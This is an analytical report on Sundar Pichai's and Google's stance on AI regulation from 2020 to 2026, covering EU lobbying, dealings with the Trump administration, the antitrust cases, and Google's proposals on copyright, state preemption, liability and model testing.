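# Sundar Pichai and the second Trump administration on AI policy

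## Pichai's case for AI regulation, 2020 to 2023

Sundar Pichai has been chief executive of Google since 2015 and of its parent company, Alphabet, since December 2019. Between 2020 and 2023 he told governments in the US and Europe that they had to regulate artificial intelligence. Since January 2025 he has dealt with a US administration that set out to remove AI rules. This report covers whether he changed his position to suit that administration, and what he and Google gave it and got from it. The answer depends a good deal on what he originally asked for, which was less than the headlines suggested.

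Pichai's dealings with Donald Trump go back to Trump's first term. In March 2019 Trump publicly accused Google of helping the Chinese military but not the American one. The year before, after staff protests, Google had promised not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Pichai met Trump on 27 March. Trump said afterwards that Pichai was "totally committed" to the US military and that they had also discussed political fairness. Google said the discussion covered the American workforce, emerging technologies and the company's work with the government, but neither Trump nor Google mentioned AI regulation.

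### January 2020: the article and the speech

In a September 2019 interview with the *Financial Times*, four months before his best-known call for regulation, Pichai suggested that existing laws might be enough for AI, with new ones where needed for particular industries such as health care or energy. He warned governments against "rushing into it in a way that prevents innovation and research", according to Biometric Update's *Google CEO suggests little new regulation needed for AI*.

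On 20 January 2020, Pichai gave the keynote at *Partnering with Europe on responsible AI*, an event held by Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels. The *Financial Times* also ran an article by him that made the same argument and reused some of the same sentences. He wrote that companies could not just build a technology and "let market forces decide how it will be used". He had no doubt that AI needed regulating, and he said the only question was how.

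His answer to that question was much more cautious, as the long quotations in 9to5Google's *Alphabet and Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for AI regulation* (2020) show. He thought the existing rules were "good starting points" for medical devices such as AI-assisted heart monitors, and he called the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a "strong foundation". Self-driving cars were the only field he named where governments would have to write new rules, and he wanted them to consider "all relevant costs and benefits" when they did. He thought good frameworks would cover safety, fairness, accountability and explainability (whether anyone can say why a system produced a given result), but he did not say what a developer would have to do to satisfy any of them. He made no specific proposals in Brussels either, according to PBS's *Google CEO calls for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2020),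 an Associated Press report that drew on the transcript.

From the start, Pichai argued that governments had to act, but proportionately, weighing potential harms against social opportunities and building on existing law. He closed the article by suggesting that the biggest risk might be failing to use AI to improve people's lives. His approach was a form of risk-based regulation, in which the strictness of the rules depends on how much harm a particular use of AI could do. Heart monitors and driverless cars would have different rules, and a harmless use might need none. The European Commission was considering a similar approach. Drozdiak (2020), in *‘A.I. needs to be regulated’*, described an early draft of its plans with binding requirements for developers in "high-risk sectors" such as health care and transport.

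On two of the harms he raised in the speech, facial recognition and deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video of real people), Pichai talked mainly about what companies should do. He said they had a responsibility "to get this right" and cited Google as an example. It had released data to help researchers detect fakes and had chosen not to offer other developers a general-purpose facial recognition tool.

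Pichai was more ambitious about international agreement. At the World Economic Forum in Davos two days later, he said that no country or group of countries could make AI safe alone and that, as with the climate, governments would need something like the Paris accord, as Bloomberg reported in Carrier Management (2020). In the same interview he called the existing American and European frameworks a "great start". Earlier that month the first Trump administration had published guidelines meant to limit regulatory overreach, while the European Commission was taking a tougher line, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News, *Google owner calls for 'proportionate approach' to AI regulation* (2020). Pichai wanted the two sides to align their rules but didn't say which should change its approach.

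Many people doubted Pichai's motives at the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) described a trend in Silicon Valley of embracing regulation "as long as the rules are written on their terms". *Sundar Pichai offers a cryptic warning against over-regulating AI* (The Next Web, 2020) said Pichai's article read like a "preemptive strike" against over-regulation. *Maybe Alphabet CEO Wants AI Regulations for the Wrong Reasons* (Governing) asked whether he wanted federal rules that resembled the ones Google had already written for itself.

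The evidence that Pichai was trying to head off stricter rules is mostly timing. The European Commission was weeks away from unveiling its plans for AI. On the day of his speech, he was due to meet Margrethe Vestager, who was in charge of those plans and had earlier fined Google more than €8 billion in antitrust cases. The Associated Press inferred that the company might be hoping to head off a broad crackdown. That is plausible, but a chief executive who sincerely wanted moderate rules would also have gone to Brussels that month. The one field where he clearly wanted new law was self-driving cars, where Alphabet's Waymo was already running a commercial taxi service and stood to benefit from clear permission to operate.

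### 2023: *60 Minutes* and the second article

Pichai returned to the subject in 2023 under much more commercial pressure. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google had rushed to respond with its own chatbot, Bard. In late March, a few days after an open letter called for a pause in developing the most powerful systems, he again called AI too important an area not to regulate, but would not commit Google to a pause (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won’t commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn*).

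In an April interview with the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, he asked this time for a specific kind of law. He said Google could keep improving its software for spotting deepfakes, much as it had with Gmail spam, but that this might not be enough: "there have to be consequences for creating deepfake videos that cause harm to society". *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’* (Prakash, 2023) quotes him more fully, including his statement that laws will be needed. This was a real change from 2020, when his answer to deepfakes had been mainly corporate responsibility. However, a law of that kind would punish people who misuse AI and needn't place any duty on the company that built the tool.

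Pichai went further on international institutions than on domestic law, though he expected them to take time. In a clip that CBS News listed separately, he said the world would "over time" have to work out "global frameworks". In another clip, he treated AI as a matter of national security and expected countries to develop treaties on it over time, according to Neowin's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls for global AI regulations*.

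People have quoted two lines from the broadcast as if they were Pichai's regulatory programme. The first, a list of regulations for the economy, laws to punish abuse and treaties among nations, is the narrator's paraphrase in the transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*. Pichai did say the second, "It's not for a company to decide", but he was talking about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. His point was that ethicists, philosophers and social scientists should help to settle what those values are. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) applied the line to regulation and contrasted it with Google's incomplete support for the EU's draft AI law. The contrast is fair enough, but the quotation doesn't quite support that broader reading.

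In his second *Financial Times* article, published on 22 May 2023, Pichai repeated that AI was too important not to regulate and added "and too important not to regulate well", which Google has used ever since. He proposed familiar limits on regulation. Legislators "may not need to start from scratch", he wrote, because existing regulations already provided useful frameworks. He called for the US and Europe to work together on "robust, pro-innovation frameworks", a phrase quoted in City AM's *Google boss Sundar Pichai warns AI is ‘too important not to regulate’*. He also said governments should draw up policy in discussion with industry experts, publishers, academics and civil society.

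Pichai's statement still included no list of obligations and no regulator. On the same day, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published a proposal for superintelligence, his term for AI far beyond the systems of the time. He suggested an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with powers to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Altman's proposal was specific enough to debate on its merits and Pichai's was not, though Prakash (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman and Google’s Sundar Pichai are now begging governments*, treated the two as the same message.

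*A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*, which Google published the same month, gives a better idea of what "regulate well" meant. In it, the company praised three approaches that put no new legal duties on developers: Singapore's AI Verify, the UK's "pro-innovation approach" and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST. AI Verify is a voluntary testing scheme, and the NIST framework is voluntary guidance. The British government planned at that point to have existing regulators apply a set of principles, with no new AI statute.

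Two days after the article, Pichai was in Brussels again, where he and Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, agreed to work on a voluntary AI Pact. The EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into four risk categories, was still being negotiated and could take up to three years to apply in full. Breton said that he and Pichai agreed they "cannot afford to wait". He wanted all major developers to follow the broad outlines of the Act early, perhaps by labelling AI systems. *'We can't afford to wait'* (Liboreiro, 2023) pointed out that the details were unclear and that the pact's voluntary nature would limit its effect. Pichai's stance was still friendlier than that of Altman, who said the same day that OpenAI might leave the European market if it could not comply with the Act.

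### What Google told Brussels in private

The AI Act is also the best test of the complaint that Google supported regulation in general but resisted specific rules, because Google put its objections in writing. In the summer of 2022 it sent a paper to the offices of EU commissioners about general-purpose AI, meaning systems like the one behind ChatGPT that can do many different tasks. Some legislators wanted the Act to treat such systems as high-risk, which would bring the strictest obligations. Google objected that they were "purpose neutral" and "not themselves high-risk", and that the label could harm consumers and hamper innovation in Europe. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, obtained the paper through freedom of information requests, and Perrigo (2023) reported its contents in *Big Tech Is Already Lobbying to Water Down Europe's AI Rules*.

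This is consistent with what Pichai had said in public. He argued in 2020 that rules should depend on how AI is used, and a system with no fixed use has no obvious place in such rules. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board at the time, similarly said that the drafters had built the Act around categories of use and that general-purpose models "don't have an inherent use case".

But the argument also suited Google. If only the use is risky, the legal burden falls on whoever puts the model to that use, often a smaller company that licenses it from Google or a rival. Critics answered that only the original developer knows how it trained the model and can fix what is wrong with it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who signed an open letter from more than 50 institutions and experts, said an exemption would spare the companies "at the heart of the AI industry" from scrutiny.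 The critics seem to have the better case here. A clinic that buys access to a model can check how it behaves on the clinic's own patients, but it can't inspect the training data or retrain the model.

It is harder to say how much the lobbying achieved. Both the European Parliament and the member states postponed the question of general-purpose AI, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) attributed the delay to a "lobby blitz" by the big technology companies. But the legislators were also facing the problem that Toner described. The EU did eventually place duties on the developers of general-purpose models, in the Act it adopted in 2024.

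### The Biden White House and the Senate

Washington had no comparable bill for Pichai to resist, and he dealt with the Biden administration through meetings and promises. On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met him and the heads of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House, and Joe Biden dropped in. Harris told them they had a legal as well as a moral responsibility for the safety of their products. Google and several other developers agreed to let outsiders test their models at a hacker convention that August.

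On 21 July 2023, Google and six other companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) promised to have people inside and outside each company test new models for dangers before release, including misuse in biology and cyberattacks. They also agreed to share information about risks with governments and one another, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and let outsiders report flaws. Other commitments were to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and could not do, and research social risks and public benefits. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, represented the company at the White House. Pichai himself signed the next such agreement, the voluntary accord with Trump of September 2026.

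Most of these promises covered only models more capable than anything then on the market. Policy specialists call the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time frontier AI models. A rule for frontier models applies because of what a model can do, before anyone has decided what to use it for. That conflicts with the approach Pichai had recommended, and Google had argued against the idea in Brussels a year earlier. In Washington, Google accepted it in a document with no penalties. The companies said they meant to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

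On 13 September 2023, Pichai attended a closed forum on AI that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held for senators. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, union leaders and civil rights advocates also attended. Schumer asked who thought government had a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand, though agreeing did not commit anyone to a specific rule. According to press reports of his prepared remarks, Pichai suggested four things for Congress to do, none of which would have restricted AI developers: support innovation through research money and immigration policy, use more AI in government, apply it to big problems such as detecting cancer, and help workers through the transition.

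Congress passed no general AI law, and state legislators began writing their own. In *7 principles for getting AI regulation right*, Walker praised the federal approach of voluntary commitments and an executive order, and noted that legislators "from Connecticut to California" were proposing legal frameworks for AI. Pichai had spent three years asking the US and Europe to align their rules. The equivalent within the US is federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Google asked the Trump administration for it in March 2025.

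## White House appearances, education funding and investment pledges

By the time Google made that request, Pichai had been in contact with Trump for about four months. After the November 2024 election, he publicly congratulated Trump on a "decisive victory", and he and Google co-founder Sergey Brin met the president-elect, according to a CNBC report that Newsio reposted. The meeting appears to have taken place at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club and home. Holmes and Varnham O'Regan reported the plan in *Google CEO Expected to Meet with Trump Thursday*, and on 13 December Semafor named Pichai among the executives who had recently made the trip.

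Google had good reason to want Trump's goodwill, because the Justice Department was asking a federal judge to break up the company. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in early December, the interviewer asked Pichai whether he had discussed the case with Trump. Pichai said their conversations had "nothing to do with ongoing litigation" and that Trump was "very focused on American competitiveness", according to techyes' *Sundar Pichai says he hasn’t discussed Google’s antitrust case with Trump* (2024). He said this before the Mar-a-Lago trip, so his denial doesn't cover what they discussed there.

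In January 2025, Google gave $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. Karan Bhatia, its head of government affairs, said the company would also stream the inauguration on YouTube and link to it from Google's homepage. Meta and Sam Altman had already announced donations of the same size. CNBC described Google as the latest technology company to try to "curry some goodwill" and noted that Trump had not ruled out antitrust enforcement.

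Pichai attended the inauguration in the Capitol Rotunda on 20 January, along with Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk. The technology executives sat near the president, in seats that normally go to his family and former presidents, according to an Associated Press report published by WTTW News, *Donald Trump, a Populist President, Flanked by Tech Billionaires* (2025). Google's main rivals did much the same, so the donation and the seat are weak evidence about Pichai in particular and mostly suggest that Google did not want to be the exception.

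### The education task force

On 4 September 2025 Pichai attended two White House events, an afternoon meeting on AI in schools and a dinner for technology executives. The afternoon event was the second meeting of the White House Task Force on AI Education, which Melania Trump chaired. Google published an edited transcript of his speech at the meeting, *CEO Sundar Pichai's remarks at the White House AI Education Taskforce* (2025).

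Pichai said Google was offering Gemini for Education, the version of its AI model for schools, to every high school in America. He suggested students could use it for the Presidential AI Challenge, a national contest the First Lady had launched the month before. He also said a Google programme for colleges had grown from 100 institutions to 200.

The largest sum in Pichai's speech was $1 billion over three years for education and job training in the US. Google had already announced it, and Pichai said the company had "recently committed" the money, but Smith (2025) listed it as an announcement in *Meet all 33 Silicon Valley power players at Trump's high-profile tech dinner*. The new detail was that $150 million of it would go to grants for AI education and "digital wellbeing", as the law firm Akin reported in *White House Hosts AI Education Task Force Meeting* (2025).

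Pichai named recipients for only $5 million, which is a thirtieth of the grant money and half a percent of the $1 billion. Code.org, a non-profit that promotes computer science teaching, would get $3 million to rework its curriculum. The Flourish Fund would get $2 million to support charities that help young people leaving foster care. He did not say who would get the rest, or whether the $1 billion was all cash. Microsoft, which made its own pledge that day, said its $4 billion over five years included AI services as well as money. Google's three years run until 2028, so it is too early to judge whether it has kept the promise.

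Free AI tools for schools are also a way to win users, and a later dispute showed how much influence Google has over classrooms. On 3 November 2026, Google announced new controls for school accounts. Gemini and Search would both be off for students until administrators turned them on, and schools that restricted the AI tools would also lose Search. Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, accused Google of using "its monopoly power to force AI into our public schools". Google replied that "schools are in control", but Farrell (2026) noted in *Google offers tepid response to accusations it would hold Search hostage* that the company had not addressed the complaint about Search.

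Pichai's 2025 offer carried no such condition, and schools could ignore it without consequence. The terms announced in November 2026 did not withdraw the offer, but under them a school that kept AI away from its students would have to find another search engine.

Pichai did not mention regulation in his speech. Melania Trump made the most cautious remarks that afternoon, saying, "As leaders and parents, we must manage AI's growth responsibly" (Price and Megerian, 2025, *Trump hosts top tech CEOs, not including Elon Musk*, Associated Press). She had lobbied Congress for penalties for sexual deepfakes, a kind of law Pichai had supported on *60 Minutes*.

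### The dinner and the $250 billion

Rain moved the dinner from the Rose Garden to the State Dining Room, where one long table had 33 places, each with a microphone. Brin sat opposite Trump, with Pichai beside him. *Pool Reports of September 4, 2025* (Goodin, 2025) records that reporters were in the room for about 25 minutes. The guests therefore made the remarks quoted from the dinner knowing the public would hear them.

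Trump asked several executives how much they were investing in the United States. Zuckerberg and Tim Cook of Apple each said $600 billion. Pichai said that Google's investment was "well north of $100 billion" and would reach $250 billion "in the next two years", as Business Today (2025) reported.

Pichai may have meant that Google would spend $250 billion over the next two years, or $125 billion a year. He may instead have meant that a running total would rise from well over $100 billion to $250 billion, which would put the additional spending below $150 billion. News reports mostly gave only the $250 billion figure and listed it beside figures for other periods. Zuckerberg's $600 billion ran through 2028, while Satya Nadella of Microsoft gave an annual figure of $75 billion to $80 billion. The numbers were also fairly loose. Zuckerberg was heard telling Trump at the dinner, "I wasn't sure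 what number you wanted."

Pichai did not say how much of the $250 billion Alphabet had already planned to spend, but the company would probably have spent most of it whoever was president. Alphabet was competing with Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI to build data centres, and in spring 2026 it raised its forecast of capital spending for that year to between $180 billion and $190 billion, according to the newsletter rubixtechai. That forecast is worldwide, but if two-thirds of the money went to the United States, 2026 alone would account for about half of the $250 billion.

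Announcing a large investment figure in front of Trump was still useful. Trump told the guests, "We're making it very easy for you in terms of electric capacity," according to The American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025), and he said the same about permits. He also said he would soon put a "fairly substantial" tariff on semiconductors but would spare companies that were building in the United States or planning to. Those concessions were valuable to a company that needs many chips and a lot of power, and Pichai gave up nothing by describing Google's existing plans as investment in America.

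He also called the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI policy programme from that July, "a great start". He had used the same phrase in Davos in 2020 about the American and European frameworks of the time, so it seems to be his usual praise for government policy. The White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025) reproduced the remark the next day, together with Brin's thanks to an administration that was "supporting our companies instead of fighting with them", although the administration was then pursuing two antitrust cases against Google.

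### The search antitrust case

In 2020, during Trump's first term, the Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that the company held an illegal monopoly. When Trump returned to office, the department dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies such as Anthropic, but it still wanted Google to sell its web browser, Chrome. The department was seeking "sweeping penalties" when the hearing on remedies opened in April 2025, according to CBS News' *Google remedy hearing on search monopoly begins today*.

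On 2 September 2025, two days before the dinner, Mehta rejected the harshest of these. Combs (2025) reported in *Google's Sundar Pichai visits White House for AI meeting* that Google kept both Chrome and Android, its phone operating system. Alphabet's market value rose by $230 billion that week.

At the dinner, Trump told Pichai that Google had had "a very good day yesterday" and invited him to talk about it. "I'm glad it's over," Pichai said, and the other guests laughed. He thanked the administration for its "constructive dialogue" and said that the case had reached "some resolution". Trump then said that Biden had prosecuted the lawsuit. Google did lose the case under Biden, but Trump's own administration had filed it. Elias pointed out in *‘I’m glad it’s over.’ Google CEO, Sundar Pichai, thanks Donald Trump* that Pichai did not correct Trump.

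A judge had granted the government much less than it asked for, but Pichai's thanks made the outcome sound like a settlement between Google and the government.

Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government's lawyers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but to stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to throw out the finding, and argued that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The two sides jointly requested oral argument as early as 9 December 2026, a request covered in Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They are also still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out Mehta's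 order, which Google says the Justice Department is trying to broaden.

### Did Google buy favour?

Several news organisations said at the time that the executives were trying to buy Trump's favour. *Big Tech bosses court favour with Trumps at White House dinner*, a *Financial Times* report published in The Irish Times, said they wanted looser regulation, more public subsidies and relief from tariffs, and that many of their companies faced a possible break-up. Price and Megerian called it a "two-way courtship", in which Trump enjoyed the attention and the companies wanted to stay on his good side.

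This description of motive is convincing. Google gave money to the inaugural fund, and Pichai publicly thanked Trump for his leadership and let a false impression about the lawsuit stand. It is hard to see a reason for these actions other than staying on good terms with a president who could hurt the company.

But the search case is weak evidence that Google bought favour with the administration. Mehta chose the remedy, and he announced it before the dinner. The donation and the Mar-a-Lago visit came earlier, but the Justice Department mostly did not back down after them. It asked for the sale of Chrome, lost, and appealed. It also sought a break-up in the separate advertising technology case, and a judge in Virginia refused that too. After that decision became public in September 2026, the department left open the possibility of another appeal, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial'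 Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

The case that Google got something from Trump is stronger in Europe. The day after the dinner, the European Commission fined the company nearly €3 billion over its advertising technology, and Trump responded by threatening tariffs. Fortune (2025) suggested that the dinner may have helped win his support. The timing fits, but Trump had already threatened tariffs that summer over European treatment of American technology companies, so he might well have done the same if Pichai had not attended.

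At the time of the dinner, Google was in talks with Trump's lawyers about a lawsuit he had brought after YouTube suspended his account following the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. Later that month, YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle it, including $22 million for a new White House ballroom. The settlement was far larger than the inaugural donation and, unlike the $250 billion, was money Google would not otherwise have spent. Google may have settled simply to end the lawsuit, but Trump's Justice Department was also trying to break up the company.

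### The spring 2026 talks on computing capacity

On 30 April 2026 Pichai met US officials to discuss a shortage of computing power for AI, according to DealBook, the *New York Times* business newsletter. TradingPedia (2026) carried Investing.com's summary of the report. AI Directory (2026) had earlier found no confirmation of such a meeting and suggested that people might be confusing it with a White House pledge on electricity for data centres, which Google and six other companies had signed on 4 March.

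According to the DealBook account, officials worried that Anthropic did not have enough computing power to run its Mythos model fully, even for its highest-priority users. If Anthropic had to ration access, the government could lose a tool it needed to repair flaws in its own software. Google makes its own AI chips, called TPUs, and supplies computing power to Anthropic, so it was an obvious company to ask. But security rules kept some TPUs out of certain classified settings, and officials were considering ways to approve them faster.

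Three days before the meeting, Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Google researchers protested the deal, as staff had protested Project Maven in 2018, but this time the company went ahead. Faster approval of Google's chips would ease the government's shortage and open more of the classified computing market to the company.

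## Google's March 2025 requests and what the government did with them

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. Two weeks later, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the public what the plan should include. The office said the plan would sustain American "AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, so companies knew which answers would be welcome. An early count by the law firm Mintz put the number of replies at 8,755 (*Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan*), and the official total was later 10,068 (NITRD, *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

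Google published its 12-page reply, *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), on 13 March. The company filing is unsigned, and Pichai's name does not appear in it. As chief executive, he is responsible for what Google asks of governments, but the filing's wording is not evidence of his personal views.

Google adapted its tone to the new government. It quoted Vice President JD Vance on the need to "catch lightning in a bottle" and complained that AI policymaking had "paid disproportionate attention to the risks", which it said was starting to change under Trump. Under Biden, Google's Kent Walker had praised the executive order on AI that Trump had recently rescinded. Google still wanted regulation to be proportionate to risk and built on existing law, as Pichai had in 2020.

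The administration published the AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and Pichai praised it at the White House dinner that September. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases ‘America’s AI Action Plan’* (2025), described the plan's goals as nonbinding. The plan mostly tells federal agencies what to do next, so even a request the administration adopted in full might not have changed any law.

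### Copyright

Developers train AI models on enormous numbers of copied texts and images, many of them under copyright. In the US their main defence is fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of protected works without permission. Courts decide it case by case, weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the original. Japan, Singapore and the European Union have text-and-data mining exceptions, which are rules in copyright statutes that allow copying for computer analysis, though the EU lets rights holders opt out of commercial mining. US law has no such separate exception.

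Google called both kinds of rule "critical" to AI training. It said they allowed developers to use publicly available copyrighted material "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and to avoid "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders".

MLex's *Google seeks AI investment, adoption from US government* (2025) described a request for "continued" fair use exceptions, which is closer to the text than some headlines that said Google wanted copyright weakened. The Verge (2025) wrote that Google and OpenAI were asking the government "to let them train AI on content they don’t own". Google did not ask Congress to amend the Copyright Act or to create a mining exception. Google's response to a British consultation had praised such exceptions a month earlier, but British law allows mining only for non-commercial research, so there Google was arguing for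 a change.

The headlines still had a point, because in March 2025 the courts hadn't settled whether training a generative model was fair use. More than 30 lawsuits on the question were under way, and Google was a defendant in at least one. By describing fair use as already covering training, Google was asking the government to take its side in the dispute. Whether it was asking for nothing new or for permission to do something illegal depends on how the courts rule.

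Google's claim about rights holders is the weak part of its argument. More than 400 Hollywood figures told the White House that AI companies should negotiate licences "just as every other industry does". If developers would otherwise have to pay for those licences, rights holders lose income when developers avoid the negotiations.

The best reply is that licences from a few big publishers could never replace the open web, because models train on so much text. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, noted that Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). By his estimate, the *New York Times* would need about 158,500 years to print that much. But this scale doesn't rule out paying those publishers, and Sag noted that some developers already do, for access to high-quality material.

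The administration made no recommendation on copyright in the Action Plan. Trump said in his speech at its launch that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every article and book, but the speech did not change the law. Sag thought that if the courts ruled against developers, only legislation could protect them, not an executive order or an agency rule.

That left the question to judges, who have given mixed answers. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that Anthropic and Meta had made fair use of books in training. The judge in the Anthropic case did not excuse the company for building a library of pirated books, and it later settled those claims for $1.5 billion. The authors suing Meta lost largely because they had not produced good evidence of harm to their market, and the judge said such copying would often be illegal.

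On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it was not fair use for ROSS Intelligence to train a search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival legal database. The Rio Times noted in a November 2026 survey of the training cases that the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI. The ruling leaves Google's main question open, but it shows that a court will not excuse copying merely because the copier was training an AI system.

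### State laws

Google asked the administration to support "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". It argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow AI development and that the subject was "properly a federal prerogative". Pichai later made a similar argument.

Google wanted a national framework "focused on protecting national security" to replace the state laws, but it did not say what the framework would require of developers. This makes the request hard to judge, because Congress could replace the state laws with a single set of strict federal rules or preempt them without replacing them, which would be deregulation.

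There is a reasonable case for a single set of rules, since a frontier model is the same product in every state and a developer cannot easily train a separate one for each. But Congress had passed no general AI law, so preemption in 2025 would mostly have removed rules. According to Mintz, an organisation of state legislators told the White House that states had built up "expertise where little existed in government" and had written laws that Congress could use as models.

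In May 2025 House Republicans went further than Google had asked, passing a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation that covered far more than frontier models. The moratorium was part of Trump's budget bill, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from R Street, a think tank that favours preemption, urged Congress to take the subject up again.

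Three weeks after the Senate vote, the administration included a much weaker measure in the Action Plan. It told agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding if the state's rules might make it less effective, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text. In the same section, the administration accepted that states may pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. Google would still have to obey the laws of a state that lost funding.

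*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were circulating preemption language again by November. They tried and failed to attach it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order in which he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened some states' broadband funding and told his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. The order matched Google's request more closely than anything before it, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

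States continued to regulate AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident, the trade publication The Paypers reported in November 2026. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will start in 2028.

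Congress has still not passed preemption, and the proposals have become less attractive to developers. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a draft that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". In July, Obernolte introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the act would set uniform national standards for the biggest developers, including independent audits and incident reports.

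A Senate draft went further in September. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would override state AI laws, legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care), and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would give Google its single national framework, but with much heavier duties than Google proposed in March 2025.

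The midterm elections made preemption on Google's terms even less likely. Democrats won both chambers and take control on 3 January 2027, according to Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. They plan a large number of AI bills, though McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected "stiff opposition" from the administration. Trump can veto their bills, and they can refuse to pass one that only overrides state laws, so any federal law will probably have to combine preemption with real obligations.

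### Liability and disclosure

On liability, Google argued that whoever has the most control over a step in building or using an AI system should be responsible for that step. A developer often cannot see what a business customer does with its model, so Google thought the customer should usually manage the risks of that use. The developer would supply documentation, such as how it trained the model. Google added, "Nor should developers bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users."

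Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, a column on the companies' submissions, objected to that sentence. It argued that Google did not want to be held responsible if somebody used a future version of Gemini to create a new pathogen, apparently because the company would not have known what the person was going to do.

Platformer's objection is good, and Google's own principle supports it. Users control what they ask for, but the developer decides how to train the model, which requests it should refuse and how thoroughly to test it before release. A developer that skipped an obvious safeguard against helping people make pathogens had control over that step, so it would be responsible for the omission under Google's principle, but the sentence about misuse would exempt it. That sentence makes more sense for ordinary cases, such as an employer who uses a general chatbot to reject job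 applicants illegally.

Google did not get an exemption. In its Action Plan, the administration ordered a review of Federal Trade Commission investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not "advance theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation". The review could protect AI companies from one federal regulator, but not from private lawsuits, most of which rely on state law. Some Democrats now want the opposite of what Google asked for. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to become majority leader, wants mandatory independent evaluation and developer liability for the risks they create (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

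Google's request on disclosure was more moderate. It opposed any requirement to publish trade secrets or details that would help people bypass a model's protections. It recommended instead model cards and technical reports, which developers already use to describe their models. The administration did not take up the point in the Action Plan. California's law requires more than Google suggested, but Google was already publishing its own safety framework before the state made it compulsory.

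### Testing for dangerous capabilities

In its submission, Google discussed severe risks mostly under the heading of national security. Platformer correctly noted that the word "safety" appeared only once, but that gives a misleading impression of the contents.

Google asked the government to develop its own ability to test frontier models in areas where it has unusual expertise, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. This is a sensible division of labour. A company can check whether its model writes dangerous computer code, but it may not know enough about nuclear weapons to recognise a dangerous answer, and the people who do know often cannot tell it. Google wanted the Commerce Department and its standards agency, NIST, to create voluntary evaluations, to write guidelines for security protocols and to research safeguards that are hard to remove from a model.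 It also asked the government to keep the Biden administration's restrictions on how national security agencies use AI.

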